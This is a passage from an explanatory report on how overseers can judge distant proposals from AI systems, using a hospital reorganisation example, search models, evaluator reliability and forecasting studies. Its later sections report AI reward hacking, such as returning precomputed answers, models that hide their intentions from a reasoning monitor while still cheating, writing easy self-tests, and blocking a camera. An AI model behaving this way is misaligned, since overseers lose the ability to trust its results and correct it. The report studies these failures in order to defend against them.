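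However, the managers in this simulation see the correct value of every quality on their map, even for designs very different from any they have tried. Gavetti and Levinthal's organisations likewise see correct averages. Both simulations therefore measure only the harm done by leaving things out, while the overseer's main worry is a model that is wrong about distant configurations.

### Borrowing knowledge from elsewhere

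Managers who lack knowledge of distant configurations often borrow it from another industry. The founder of the toy chain Toys "R" Us modelled it on the supermarket, and the founder of Staples then asked whether there could be a Toys "R" Us for office supplies. *Strategy Making in Novel and Complex Worlds* (Gavetti, Levinthal and Rivkin, 2005) simulates firms that reason this way. A firm facing a new industry looks for a familiar one that shares certain features, copies its broad policies and searches locally from there.

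Such analogies were especially useful when policies interacted with one another, so that managers could not easily split the problem into parts. But experience helped only if managers understood which features made industries alike. For those managers, experience in more industries steadily improved performance, while more experience in the same industries soon stopped helping. Firms that followed the analogy too strictly could also do badly.

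Gavetti and colleagues illustrate this danger with Enron, an energy company that expected trading in broadband capacity to resemble its trade in gas and electricity. Both markets had fragmented demand and opaque prices, but broadband capacity did not suit the standard contracts that made gas trading efficient, and the venture was a disaster. If the hospital's AI system supports its proposal with results from other hospitals, the overseer should ask which features those hospitals share with this one and why those features matter for the proposal.

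### Predictions learned from data

A model can also learn from many measured configurations and predict the rest. Protein engineers rely on such models and can check them more thoroughly than a hospital could, because they can make and measure thousands of designs.

In *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape* (2023), Fahlberg, Freschlin and colleagues trained several kinds of model on nearly all the variants of GB1 with one or two changes. GB1 is a small part of a bacterial protein that binds to antibodies. The researchers then used the models to design variants with 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 changes. In yeast cells, they tested 41 designs from each of eight predictors at each distance, nearly 2,000 in all.

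All the models produced working designs with five and ten changes, two and a half to five times as many as in the training data. The two simplest kinds of model did best, and nearly all their designs at these distances bound more strongly than the original protein. Success fell sharply beyond ten changes. Fahlberg and colleagues examined 20 designs more closely. All five strong binders with five to ten changes bound more strongly than the original, while all five binders with 20 changes bound more weakly. The most distant design that still worked had 20 changes and bound much more weakly than the original.

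The more complex models failed differently. Some of their designs with as many as 50 changes still appeared to fold into a stable shape but no longer bound to the antibody. The models seem to have learned general rules about folding that held even for these heavily changed designs, while what they had learned about binding did not. Similarly, a model of a hospital might correctly predict how many beds a new schedule needs but be wrong about whether nurses can work well on unfamiliar wards.

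The protein was an easier case than the hospital, so the result at ten changes offers limited reassurance to an overseer whose proposal has only three. Every change that the two simplest models proposed was beneficial on its own, so the models could succeed by combining changes that already worked. The hospital is at a local peak, where any change made alone does harm.

*Biophysics-based protein language models for protein engineering* (2025) tests these two situations separately. In one test, models were trained on single changes and used to predict the effects of several changes at once. The rank correlation between predicted and measured performance was generally above 0.75, and a model that just added up the single effects also did well. In the other test, models were trained only on variants that performed worse than the original and tested on ones that performed better. On most of the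 proteins, every model's correlation was below 0.3. One explanation is that the ways to break a protein differ from the ways to improve it.

The second test is closer to the hospital's position, because everything the hospital has tried performs worse than current practice. GB1 was the exception in that test, with correlations of at least 0.55 for all the models trained on measured variants. Fahlberg and colleagues' designs may therefore have succeeded partly because GB1 is unusually predictable.

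Knowledge of how a system works can help a model go beyond its data. *Overcoming extrapolation challenges of deep learning by incorporating physics* (2026) tested models on kinds of mutation that were not in their training data for the same positions. Adding features based on physics raised the correlation from 0.52 to 0.74 for a fluorescent protein and from 0.18 to 0.33 for an enzyme. The gain was substantial, but the enzyme predictions remained poor. *D-LIM* (2026) describes a neural network with built-in assumptions about how genes affect an organism's traits and how traits affect fitness. According to the paper, such a model can be expected to be usable beyond its training data within a certain range, while ordinary neural networks cannot.

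For the hospital, this favours a simulator that represents beds, theatres and nurses over a formula fitted to past performance. A bed holds one patient under any schedule, so that part of the simulator should remain correct however far a proposal is from current practice. The simulator's assumptions about how staff behave might not hold under a very different schedule.

### Penalising doubtful predictions

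Models that make similar predictions about familiar configurations can make very different predictions about distant ones. Fahlberg and colleagues trained 100 neural networks to make predictions about variants of a protein. The networks had the same structure and training data, and differed only in the random numbers from which training started. Their predictions matched closely for variants within two changes of the original protein, but diverged more and more for variants further away, where some predicted values were too extreme to be plausible.

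This disagreement can serve as a warning. Fahlberg and colleagues combined the 100 networks' predictions in two ways, taking either the median or the 5th percentile. 95 of the 100 networks predict a value above the 5th percentile, so a design scores well on that measure only if nearly all of them rate it highly. Using the 5th percentile instead of the median makes little difference near the data, but far away it lowers the score of any design on which the networks disagree.

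Suppose the hospital's overseer had 100 versions of a simulator that all fitted the known results. If their median prediction for 111 was 0.70 and the 5th percentile was 0.30, the proposal would beat current practice, at 0.60, on the median but not on the 5th percentile, which is the cautious score. Rejecting the proposal because of its cautious score would protect the hospital in World B but miss the gain of 0.30 in World A. A low cautious score means that the predictions vary widely or are generally poor, and the overseer should find out which.

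In the protein experiment, both combined predictors did much better than single networks of the same kind. The cautious predictor produced the most distant working design, but the median predictor did about as well overall. The experiment is therefore better evidence for combining many models than for pessimism.

Models can also agree because they share a mistaken assumption. If all 100 versions of the hospital's simulator added up the effects of single changes, they would all predict 0.30 for 111. The cautious score would also be 0.30, with no sign of uncertainty, and in World A it would be wrong by 0.60. The overseer should therefore compare models that make different assumptions about how the changes interact.

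A simpler precaution is to limit the number of changes to what tests have supported. For the GB1 models, that limit would be about ten, which people could learn only by making and measuring the more distant designs.

### Testing the model at the right distance

Developers usually test a predictive model by keeping back part of their data and checking its predictions on that part. Fahlberg and colleagues showed that this can lead them to choose the wrong model for designs with more changes than those tested. They measured how well their models could identify the 100 best of 121,174 GB1 variants with four changes each. The most complex kind of model did best on this test, but it did worse than the simple ones at designing variants with 5, 10 or 20 changes.

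The same happens in the hospital. A simulator that only added up the effects of single changes would never be wrong by more than 0.05 about a pair of changes, and an overseer might well be satisfied with that. But testing the simulator on pairs would not reveal its much larger error for the whole proposal in World A.

An overseer should therefore trust a map or simulator to judge a distant proposal only if it has already predicted the results of changes at a comparable distance. Distance here means distance from the model's training data, which may differ from distance from current practice. *Learning sequence-function relationships with scalable, interpretable Gaussian processes* (2025) fitted models to variants of the protein GB1 that differ at up to four strongly interacting positions. Trained on more than a tenth of the roughly 160,000 variants, a model with pairwise interactions explained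 close to 75 per cent of the variance in the others. About four-fifths of the possible variants differ from the original at all four positions, so a representative training sample consists mostly of distant variants, and the model did not have to extrapolate to them from near ones.

The hospital cannot measure thousands of configurations, but other hospitals may have reorganised several connected methods at once. The overseer could give the simulator only the information available before each reorganisation and compare its prediction with what happened. If an AI system built the simulator, the overseer would also need to make sure that the system's training data did not include the results. The cases should include failures and involve interactions similar to those in the proposal. Changes to a hospital's billing, catering and parking, for example, would not test whether the simulator can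 predict those interactions.

If most of the reorganisations failed, a simulator that always predicted failure would usually be right but wouldn't help to recognise World A. A more useful test is whether the reorganisations it rated highly did better than the others. The simulator should also predict outcomes better than adding up the effects of single changes does, since otherwise modelling the interactions hasn't improved the forecast.

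There may be too few comparable cases for such a test. The overseer can still check parts of the simulator separately, for example whether it correctly predicts the number of free beds from a theatre schedule. These checks can expose a faulty simulator. Even an untested simulator can reveal obvious problems, such as a ward without enough nurses on Mondays, before the hospital spends money on a trial. But if the simulator predicts 0.90 for the whole proposal and has never been tested on a comparable change, that figure is still a hypothesis about the three-way interaction.

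## How do an evaluator's errors affect what gets accepted?

A simulator, a surgeon or a second AI system may wrongly approve the hospital's proposal in World B, where adopting it would do great harm, or wrongly reject it in World A, where adopting it would be a large improvement. How often the overseer makes each mistake depends on how accurate the evaluators are and how the overseer combines their evaluations.

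### Combining fallible evaluators

In most early simulations of search, a firm recognised every improvement it came across. In *Two Faces of Search* (2007), Knudsen and Levinthal instead made each evaluator more likely to accept an alternative the larger its advantage over current practice. A perfect evaluator accepts every improvement and nothing else. A less able one often accepts slight losses and misses slight gains, but is less likely to be wrong about large differences. Knudsen and Levinthal then combined several such evaluators in different structures.

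The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz introduced two basic structures for combining evaluators' judgments in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985). Evaluators tell one another only whether they judge a project good or bad. A hierarchy accepts a project only if every evaluator approves it, while a polyarchy accepts it if at least one does. If each of two evaluators independently approves a project with probability p, the hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability p(2 − p).

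Suppose each of the hospital's evaluators would approve the proposal 80 per cent of the time in World A and 20 per cent of the time in World B. Before anyone evaluates the proposal, the probability of World A is 20 per cent, the NK model's figure for a blind jump. Adoption requires that probability to be above 57 per cent.

| Who has to approve | Approval in World A | Approval in World B | Probability of World A after approval |
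|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Both of two (hierarchy) | 64% | 4% | 80% |
| Either of two (polyarchy) | 96% | 36% | 40% |
| Both members of at least one of two pairs | 87% | 8% | 74% |

It takes two independent approvals to justify adoption. But the hierarchy rejects the proposal 36 per cent of the time in World A. The mixed structure in the last row reduces that to 13 per cent, but needs up to four evaluators. Knudsen and Levinthal also found that mixtures of hierarchy and polyarchy did best on rugged landscapes. *Design of Decision-Making Organizations* shows, with a general proof, how to build the most reliable structures between these two extremes for a given number of evaluators.

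A hierarchy can also save work. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) notes that a hierarchy accepts the same projects as a committee that must be unanimous, but that their evaluation costs can be very different. If the hospital received many proposals like this one, the second evaluator in the hierarchy would see only the 32 per cent that the first had approved.

These figures assume that the evaluators' errors are independent. If both evaluators rely on the same simulator and always agree, the probability of World A stays at 50 per cent after the second approval. An overseer who treated them as independent would estimate that probability at 80 per cent and adopt the proposal.

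Evaluators may also behave differently when they know that others will check the same proposal. In the first large-sample test of Sah and Stiglitz's model, Csaszar (2012) found, as expected, that decentralised structures accept more projects, missing fewer good ones but adopting more bad ones. But in a laboratory experiment, Christensen, Knudsen and Warglien, in *Role ambiguity and endogenous adaptation*, found that people made less effort when they clearly understood how to exploit the structure. Participants whose positions were switched at random did not change their behaviour. Christensen and colleagues call their results only suggestive, but an overseer could easily take a similar precaution by not telling reviewers who goes first.

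### When errors help a search

An organisation that changes one choice at a time can benefit from an evaluator's mistakes, because wrongly accepting a slightly harmful change can move it off a local peak and within reach of a higher one.

Levitan and Kauffman (1995), in *Adaptive Walks with Noisy Fitness Measurements*, simulated an evaluator's errors by adding random noise to the performance values on NK landscapes. Searches with a little noise did better than those with none. With more noise, searches began to "melt" off the peaks and wander over larger and larger regions.

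Hovhannisian (2004), in *“Imperfect” Local Search Strategies on Technology Landscapes*, looked for the best amount of noise when N is 20. At K = 0, where there is only one peak, noise did not help. At K = 3, the best results came when the evaluator could be wrong by up to 0.05 in either direction. On more rugged landscapes, the best limit rose from about 0.06 to 0.11. But firms with the best amount of noise adopted many more changes than firms with a perfect evaluator, up to 30 times as many on the more rugged landscapes. The simulation did not account for the disruption these changes would cause.

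How much noise a firm could tolerate depended on its memory. Some firms compared each new configuration with the best they had ever had, and others only with their current one. Those that used only their current configuration reached higher performance at the optimal noise level, but with too much noise, a series of mistakes could greatly reduce their performance. Firms that remembered their best configuration still did better than firms with a perfect evaluator when errors were as large as 0.20, at least on fairly rugged landscapes.

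Hovhannisian got very similar results after replacing the noise with a fixed bonus for every new configuration, so the benefit does not depend on randomness. Baumann and Martignoni (2011), in *Evaluating the New*, studied such a bonus in more detail, with N = 8 and usually K = 5. Over 500 periods, firms that slightly overrated new options did better than firms that judged them correctly. When the bonus was above about 0.1, firms kept leaving good configurations for other options. Correct evaluation was best over only five periods, and also when the landscape had a single peak or the environment changed every ten periods.

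Baumann and Martignoni also let firms change up to three choices at once. The best bonus shrank as the search widened, because a wide search already explores a lot. An overseer considering distant proposals therefore has less reason to tolerate optimism than a manager trying out small changes.

Suppose the hospital changes one method at a time and overrates every alternative by 0.08. It accepts morning admission alone because it rates 0.55 as 0.63, and then adds pooled theatre time because it rates 0.48 as 0.56. In World A, it eventually adds mobile nurses as well, reaches 0.90 and stays there. In World B, it never adopts 111, because it rates 0.20 as only 0.28. It keeps moving among four configurations and averages about 0.55, so its optimism lowers its average performance by only 0.05.

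This works because the evaluator is never wrong by more than 0.08, even about 111. The hospital's overseer has no evaluator that accurate. In World B, a forecast of 0.90 would be wrong by 0.70, and adopting the proposal because of it would be too large a mistake for the next step to correct easily.

### How much to believe a score

Evaluators often give a score instead of a yes or no. If the scores contain errors, the overseer should move each one towards the value that they would expect without it:

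estimate = prior mean + r × (score − prior mean)

The prior mean is the average performance of comparable proposals. The reliability r is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between proposals, so it is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one whose scores are pure noise. The rule is exact when true values and errors are independent and normally distributed, and the errors average zero.

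Suppose the prior mean is 0 and current performance is 1, measured in standard deviations. If r is 0.5, a proposal needs a score above 2 before the overseer should expect it to beat current practice. If r is 0.2, it needs a score above 5.

For the hospital, the NK model gives an untried configuration a prior mean of 0.50. If the proposal's performance could take any value, not just 0.90 or 0.20, a score of 0.90 would imply an estimate of 0.70 with r = 0.5. With r = 0.2, the estimate would be only 0.58, which is below the 0.60 of current practice. The same score would therefore justify adoption only if it came from an evaluator with r above 0.25.

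A proposal further from current practice needs a higher score to be accepted, because the prior mean falls towards the average of all configurations and the evaluator's errors probably grow. The table continues the earlier example in which each change multiplies the correlation with current performance by 0.9. It assumes that current performance is 1 and that the variance of the evaluator's error grows by 0.2 with each change.

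| Number of changes | Prior mean | Reliability r | Score needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 4.6 |

An overseer who requires the same score at every distance from current practice will therefore either reject good nearby proposals or accept poor distant ones. The overseer should estimate r from proposals at a similar distance, as with a simulator's accuracy.

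### Choosing the best of many candidates

An AI system can score many versions of a proposal and submit only the one with the highest score. Suppose it drafts 100 versions of the hospital's plan, with different rosters and theatre schedules. Their true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the errors in their scores have a variance of 4. The scores then have a variance of 5, so r is 0.2.

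The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The scores have a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24, so the winner's expected score is about 5.6. Its expected true value is 0.2 times that, or about 1.1. The other 4.5 points are error, even though nobody tried to deceive the overseer, because the AI system chose the version with the highest sum of quality and error.

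Selecting the highest-scoring of 100 versions still helps. The winner's expected true value is 1.1, compared with 0 for a version picked at random and 2.5 for the one a perfect evaluator would pick. If current performance is 1, the winner has only about a 55 per cent chance of being an improvement. Scoring 10,000 versions instead of 100 would raise the winner's expected score from 5.6 to 8.6, but its expected true value only to 1.7.

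The updating rule already corrects for this selection if the overseer knows r. If the overseer thinks r is 0.5 when it is really 0.2, the estimate for the winner will be 2.8 instead of 1.1. The same mistake would matter much less for a version that scored 1, whose estimate would be 0.5 instead of 0.2. The harder an AI system searches for high scores, the more it matters that the overseer has the right r.

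The calculation also assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. With normal errors, a score of 5.6 usually comes from a fairly good version combined with a fairly large error, because reaching it through either alone would require a very unusual value. Some evaluators have heavy-tailed errors, meaning that enormous errors are uncommon but far more frequent than in a normal distribution. For example, a simulator might work well for most rosters but give absurdly high scores to a few because it fails to track patients who stay overnight. The easiest way to get the highest score is then to trigger such an error, and the winning version may be no better than average.

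Suppose the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, which looks like a normal distribution but has much heavier tails, and half of them fall between -1 and 1. On a typical version, this evaluator is more accurate than the previous one, half of whose errors fell between -1.35 and 1.35. But a longer search makes the result worse. The highest-scoring of ten versions would have an expected true value of about 0.4. The highest-scoring of 100 would typically score about 46, but its expected true value would be only about 0.06.

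In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a related result for language models trained to get high scores. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high score while being no more useful than before training, even if training penalises it for departing from its original behaviour. The scoring models they tested seemed to have light-tailed errors, so the problem is not inevitable. An overseer can look for it by examining the highest-scoring proposals one by one, because an evaluator can be accurate on average and still make rare, enormous mistakes.

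### Optimising against a learned score

Developers of language models often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and then optimise the language model to get high scores from it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as this optimisation gets stronger. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised a language model for the smaller models' scores.

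The large model's score at first rose along with the smaller model's, then levelled off and fell while the smaller model's score kept rising. When the language model produced n answers and the smaller model picked the best, the large model's score changed by approximately:

d × (α − βd)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model, and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the selected answers have moved from what the language model would normally produce. For the best of 100 answers, d is about 1.9, and for the best of 10,000 it is about 2.9. The large model's score is highest at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance.

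Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline. The experiment used language models that are now far out of date, and it measured quality with another model instead of human judgement. Its lasting result is that quality can fall while the score rises.

Later work explains when to expect this. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proved that picking the highest-scoring answer can work well with the right number of candidates, but that too many can make the result worse. It also introduced a method that gives less weight to uncertain high scores and does not deteriorate as the number of candidates grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) showed that a rise in true quality followed by a fall is typical of a broad class of selection methods, and proposed a way to find the best point to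 stop. Finding that point requires some measurements of true quality, which for a hospital would be the results of reorganisations that somebody has tried.

More capable systems can also find faults in the scoring procedure. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported such cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one, OpenAI's o3 model had to write a faster program, but instead it found the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated and returned that. METR found such behaviour in about 30 per cent of o3's runs on one set of research tasks. This differs from picking a lucky candidate because the system searches for the evaluator's mistakes.

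Adding another evaluator may not help if the AI system learns to satisfy that one too. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, used one model to read another's written reasoning and flag plans to cheat on programming tasks. When they penalised flagged reasoning during training, the trained model learned to hide its intentions and often kept cheating. An overseer should therefore keep at least one evaluator that plays no part in training the AI system or choosing its proposals. If the AI system can revise and resubmit a rejected proposal many times, even that evaluator gradually becomes part of the selection.

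### Sampling from good proposals instead of taking the best

One way to limit this problem is to optimise less. Jessica Taylor (2016), in *Quantilizers*, proposed starting from a distribution of actions that people already trust, such as the plans that experienced hospital managers would draw up. A quantilizer ranks these plans by score and picks one at random from the best fraction q (the best tenth if q = 0.1).

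This gives a guarantee about harms that the score does not measure. A quantilizer cannot choose any plan more than 1/q times as often as the trusted distribution would, so for any cost that is never negative:

expected cost ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the trusted distribution

If one in 200 of the managers' plans would seriously endanger patients, at most one in 20 of the plans chosen with q = 0.1 would do so. This guarantee holds even if the score is completely wrong about safety. But it depends on how safe the trusted distribution is, and filling the list with the AI system's own proposals does not make them trustworthy.

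Choosing a plan from the best tenth reduces the expected gain. In the example with r = 0.2 and normal errors, such a plan has an expected true value of about 0.8, compared with 1.1 for the best of 100. If current performance is 1, the plan from the best tenth is not worth adopting. To expect an improvement, the overseer would have to reduce q from 0.1 to about 0.03, which would raise the limit on expected harm from ten to 33 times the trusted level.

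The same limit applies to unusual successes. If the managers would propose the hospital's full reorganisation (111) only once in 1,000 plans, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would choose it at most once in 100, even in World A and with a perfect score. It would never choose a distant proposal that no manager would draw up. Quantilizers suit an overseer who wants somewhat better versions of familiar plans, but they lose most of the gains from distant proposals, which might have been the reason to use an AI system.

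### Approving one step at a time

Another response is to change what the AI system learns to aim for. *MONA* (short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses plans that exploit a scoring procedure over several steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step earns credit for everything that follows from it, so a system can learn to prepare a trick early and benefit later. With MONA, a step earns credit only for its immediate result and for the overseer's approval. The overseer judges whether the step is likely to be useful, and later results do not change its reward.

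In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training rewarded it for programs that passed its own tests, so it learned to write tests that were easy to pass. With MONA, the reward for the tests did not depend on whether the later program passed them, so the model gained nothing by making them easy. In another experiment, a simulated agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, monitored by a camera. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera with a box and push more boxes into the hole. With MONA, it did not learn to do this, because blocking the camera earned no credit for the boxes pushed in afterward.

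The overseer did not have to recognise the tricks to prevent them, which is a considerable advantage when an AI system may find strategies that people do not understand. But MONA does not stop a system from misleading the overseer in a single step, such as by making a persuasive case for the hospital to adopt 111 all at once.

A system trained with MONA can also miss good plans whose value the overseer cannot foresee. Every route to 111 that makes one change at a time lowers performance until the last step. In World A, a system rewarded for the final result, as in ordinary training, could learn that the last step raises performance to 0.90. Under MONA, it would learn to take the early steps only if the overseer approved of them despite the losses, and an overseer who cannot tell World A from World B has little reason to approve.

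## How well do people and AI systems judge new proposals before trying them?

How much to trust an evaluator's approval of an untried proposal depends on the evaluator's record with such proposals. Researchers can measure that record by collecting scores for a set of proposals, carrying all of them out, and comparing the scores with the results. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, did this with 43 ideas for research on language models. An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced 24 of the ideas, and human experts had produced the other 19. Expert reviewers had scored all of them in an earlier study. Si and colleagues assigned each idea at random to a researcher interested in its topic, who spent about 100 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper. A new group of 58 experts then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

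| Score (1–10) | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | Correlation before/after, AI | Correlation before/after, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 | −0.32 | 0.21 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.09 | 0.16 |

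The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before the projects were carried out, but lower on all of them afterward. The final differences between the two groups could be due to chance, but the AI ideas' scores clearly fell further. Changes made during the projects explain little of this. In six AI projects, the researchers replaced a planned evaluation by people with an automatic one, but excluding those projects did not change the result. Si and colleagues give more weight to how the first reviewers reasoned. Many assumed that the method would work, and few noticed missing comparisons or high running costs, which became obvious once reviewers could see the experiments.

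The correlations are more worrying for an overseer than the averages. Within each group, the ideas that scored well beforehand were hardly more likely to score well afterwards. The sample is small, so the true correlation for the effectiveness of AI ideas could be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54. Reviewers also disagree about finished papers, which lowers the correlation. The study therefore gives no reason to rely on the first scores, though it doesn't prove they were worthless. The ideas all concerned ways of prompting language models, and the AI model is more than two years old, so scores may fall by a different amount today.

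### Novelty and expertise

Reviewers' scores also depend on how new a proposal is and how well the reviewers know its field. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a real grant competition at an American medical school for *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016). They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers and applicants did not know each other's identities.

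Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise. The closest reviewers scored proposals about 1.1 points lower on a ten-point scale than the most distant reviewers did. If only the closest experts had scored the proposals, the average proposal would have moved more than 30 places in the ranking. The researchers think close experts notice more flaws. They also found signs that these experts' rankings were more meaningful than the averages of larger, less expert groups, especially among the best proposals.

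Highly novel proposals also got lower scores, by a similar amount, although a little novelty raised scores. The lower scores may reflect a bias against distant proposals or a sound judgment that they were less promising. On an NK landscape, a distant configuration is on average worse than a good current one, so a sensible evaluator would also score it lower. Boudreau and colleagues had no measure of the proposals' true quality and could not rule out that the most novel ones were less promising.

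A more recent experiment, *Beyond feasibility filters* (2026), suggests that different kinds of expert are useful for different things. In it, 354 evaluators judged 101 designs for a NASA robotic arm. Compared with specialists, people whose expertise spanned several fields gave higher ratings for novelty but similar ratings for feasibility, while people from neighbouring fields gave higher ratings for both. The hospital's overseer could ask theatre managers and ward sisters whether each part of the plan is workable, and ask someone who has run both theatres and wards how the parts would affect one another. But the differences in ratings do not show whose ratings were right.

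### Language models as forecasters

Comparing AI evaluators only with people also fails to show whether their judgments are accurate. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Evaluating Strategic Decisions*, Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025) asked language models to rank business models, which are plans for how a company will make money. Single evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but rankings that combined many evaluations tended to resemble those of human experts. This makes the models an inexpensive substitute for an expert panel, but the study measured their agreement with experts, not whether they could predict a business's later success. The resemblance may not extend to judgments of novelty. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI-written reviews of papers concentrate on technical validity and put less emphasis on novelty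 than expert reviews do.

Several studies from 2026 compare AI forecasts with actual results. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had AI systems propose and carry out changes to programs for eight tasks, such as recognising dog breeds or predicting taxi fares. Five models then predicted the new score from the existing program, its score, the idea and the altered code. Over 269 ideas, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was right 82 per cent of the time about whether the score would get better or worse, and the correlation between its predictions and the results was 0.70. The weakest, Kimi K3, was right 69 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.36. Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5 predicted results far better for a program that detects abusive comments than for one that recognises dog breeds.

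Figures from Bansal and colleagues imply that when Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of two standard deviations, the actual improvement was about 1.6 on average, and for Kimi K3 it was about 1.2. (The average result per unit predicted is the squared correlation divided by the slope they report, which gives 0.49/0.61 = 0.80 for Opus 5.5.) An overseer should therefore move an AI system's forecast towards the average, as the updating rule requires. Bansal and colleagues also conclude that all the models underestimate large changes, since Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2 on average when a change improved the score by two standard deviations. That comparison starts from the actual result, whereas an overseer has to start from the prediction.

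Suppose an evaluator were right about the hospital's proposal 82 per cent of the time in either world. Its approval would raise the probability of World A from 20 per cent to 53 per cent, just short of the 57 per cent needed for adoption. If the evaluator were right 69 per cent of the time, its approval would raise the probability to only 36 per cent. Even these figures are probably too favourable, because the forecaster knew the score of the working program that each idea altered. The AI systems also wrote half of the ideas to make the score worse, which may have made it easier to guess whether the score would rise or fall.

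AI models predict the results of experiments better when they are given the results of earlier ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, gathered 2,653 records of experiments from nine research settings. With records from the same setting, the average rank correlation between predicted and actual results rose from 0.51 to 0.77. In a separate test with records only from other settings, it rose from 0.63 to 0.73. In one setting, the weakest of 13 models with records did better than the strongest without them. This suggests an overseer may gain more by giving an AI evaluator the organisation's own trial results than by buying a better model.

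Records from other settings can also mislead. Variants of a training method called Muon had mostly helped elsewhere, so a simple statistical method that looked for similar past changes predicted a gain of 0.018 for one of them in a new setting. The variant instead caused a loss of 0.036 because the new setting already used Muon, an interaction the statistical method missed. A language model without any records predicted a loss of 0.035. Reports from other hospitals could mislead the overseer in the same way.

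AI models can be very good at running experiments even when they predict the results imperfectly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 machine-learning experiments. Recent models' error was about halfway between the error from repeating the previous score and the smallest error that random variation allows. Yet when models could choose experiments, see the results and choose again, Opus 5.5 used computing time about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task. A wrong forecast in that setting wastes a few hours on one machine, but the hospital's overseer cannot correct a wrong forecast about 111 so easily.

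Results outside machine learning are mixed. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* tested GPT-4, now an old model, on 469 effects from American survey experiments. Its predictions correlated strongly with the results, even for studies not yet public when its training data ended, and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. But they overestimated the size of the effects. In the natural sciences, *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, the newest from late 2025, on 405 questions about recent experiments. The models answered 14 to 26 per cent correctly, and human experts about 20 per cent.

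The experts were much better than the models at judging when their own predictions would be right. They were right about 80 per cent of the time on questions they considered answerable without an experiment, and about 5 per cent of the time on those they considered unanswerable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20 per cent regardless of their stated confidence. However, the models did better on the questions that the experts considered answerable. An overseer could therefore ask people which parts of a proposal can be predicted without a trial, and use the AI system's forecasts only for those parts.

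### Fluent presentation

Language models write clear, well-organised proposals whether or not the content is sound. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, argue that this misleads evaluators, because people mistake the ease of reading fluent text for merit. They call their approach a "human bottleneck" framework because the limit is how people judge ideas, and it remains as AI improves. AI systems also produce far more proposals, and evaluators rely more on surface impressions when they are busy.

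To keep presentation from affecting evaluation, they suggest that the organisation put all the proposals into one plain format and hide who or what wrote them before anyone scores them. A language model can do the rewriting. The hospital could reduce each proposal to a list of the changes, what each change depends on, the expected results, the costs and the evidence. Someone would have to check that the rewriting had not dropped anything important, such as the need for a blood test the day before a morning admission.

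De Freitas and colleagues base this advice on earlier research and did not test it themselves. Its benefit may also be limited. In the study that supplied Si and colleagues' ideas, the researchers had already used a common template and a language model to even out the writing style, yet reviewers still scored the AI ideas higher than the later results justified. A plain format removes an unfair advantage, but the evaluator still has to judge whether the proposal would succeed.

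AI evaluators may also be sensitive to presentation. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained models to pick the better of two research ideas and checked whether paraphrasing changed their choices. An overseer can easily run a similar check by submitting one proposal in several wordings. If the scores differ widely, the evaluator is responding to the wording.

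De Freitas and colleagues describe a field experiment in which an AI system advised people on which submissions to pass or reject. The advice improved decisions when the system gave no reasons. When it added written reasons, people followed the advice more often, especially advice to reject, but became no better at telling good advice from bad. They looked less closely at the submissions themselves, and the effect was strongest in borderline cases.

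De Freitas and colleagues therefore suggest withholding the reasons during screening. For a single distant proposal, the overseer would then lack the AI system's explanation of how the changes interact, which most needs checking. As a compromise, evaluators could study the proposal and record their own scores before reading the explanation and testing its claims one by one.

### Move 37

Experts can also be wrong to doubt a strange proposal. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo made a move that had a probability of about 1 in 10,000 under its own model of human play. Commentators at first thought it might be a mistake, but the move turned out to be strong, and AlphaGo won the game.

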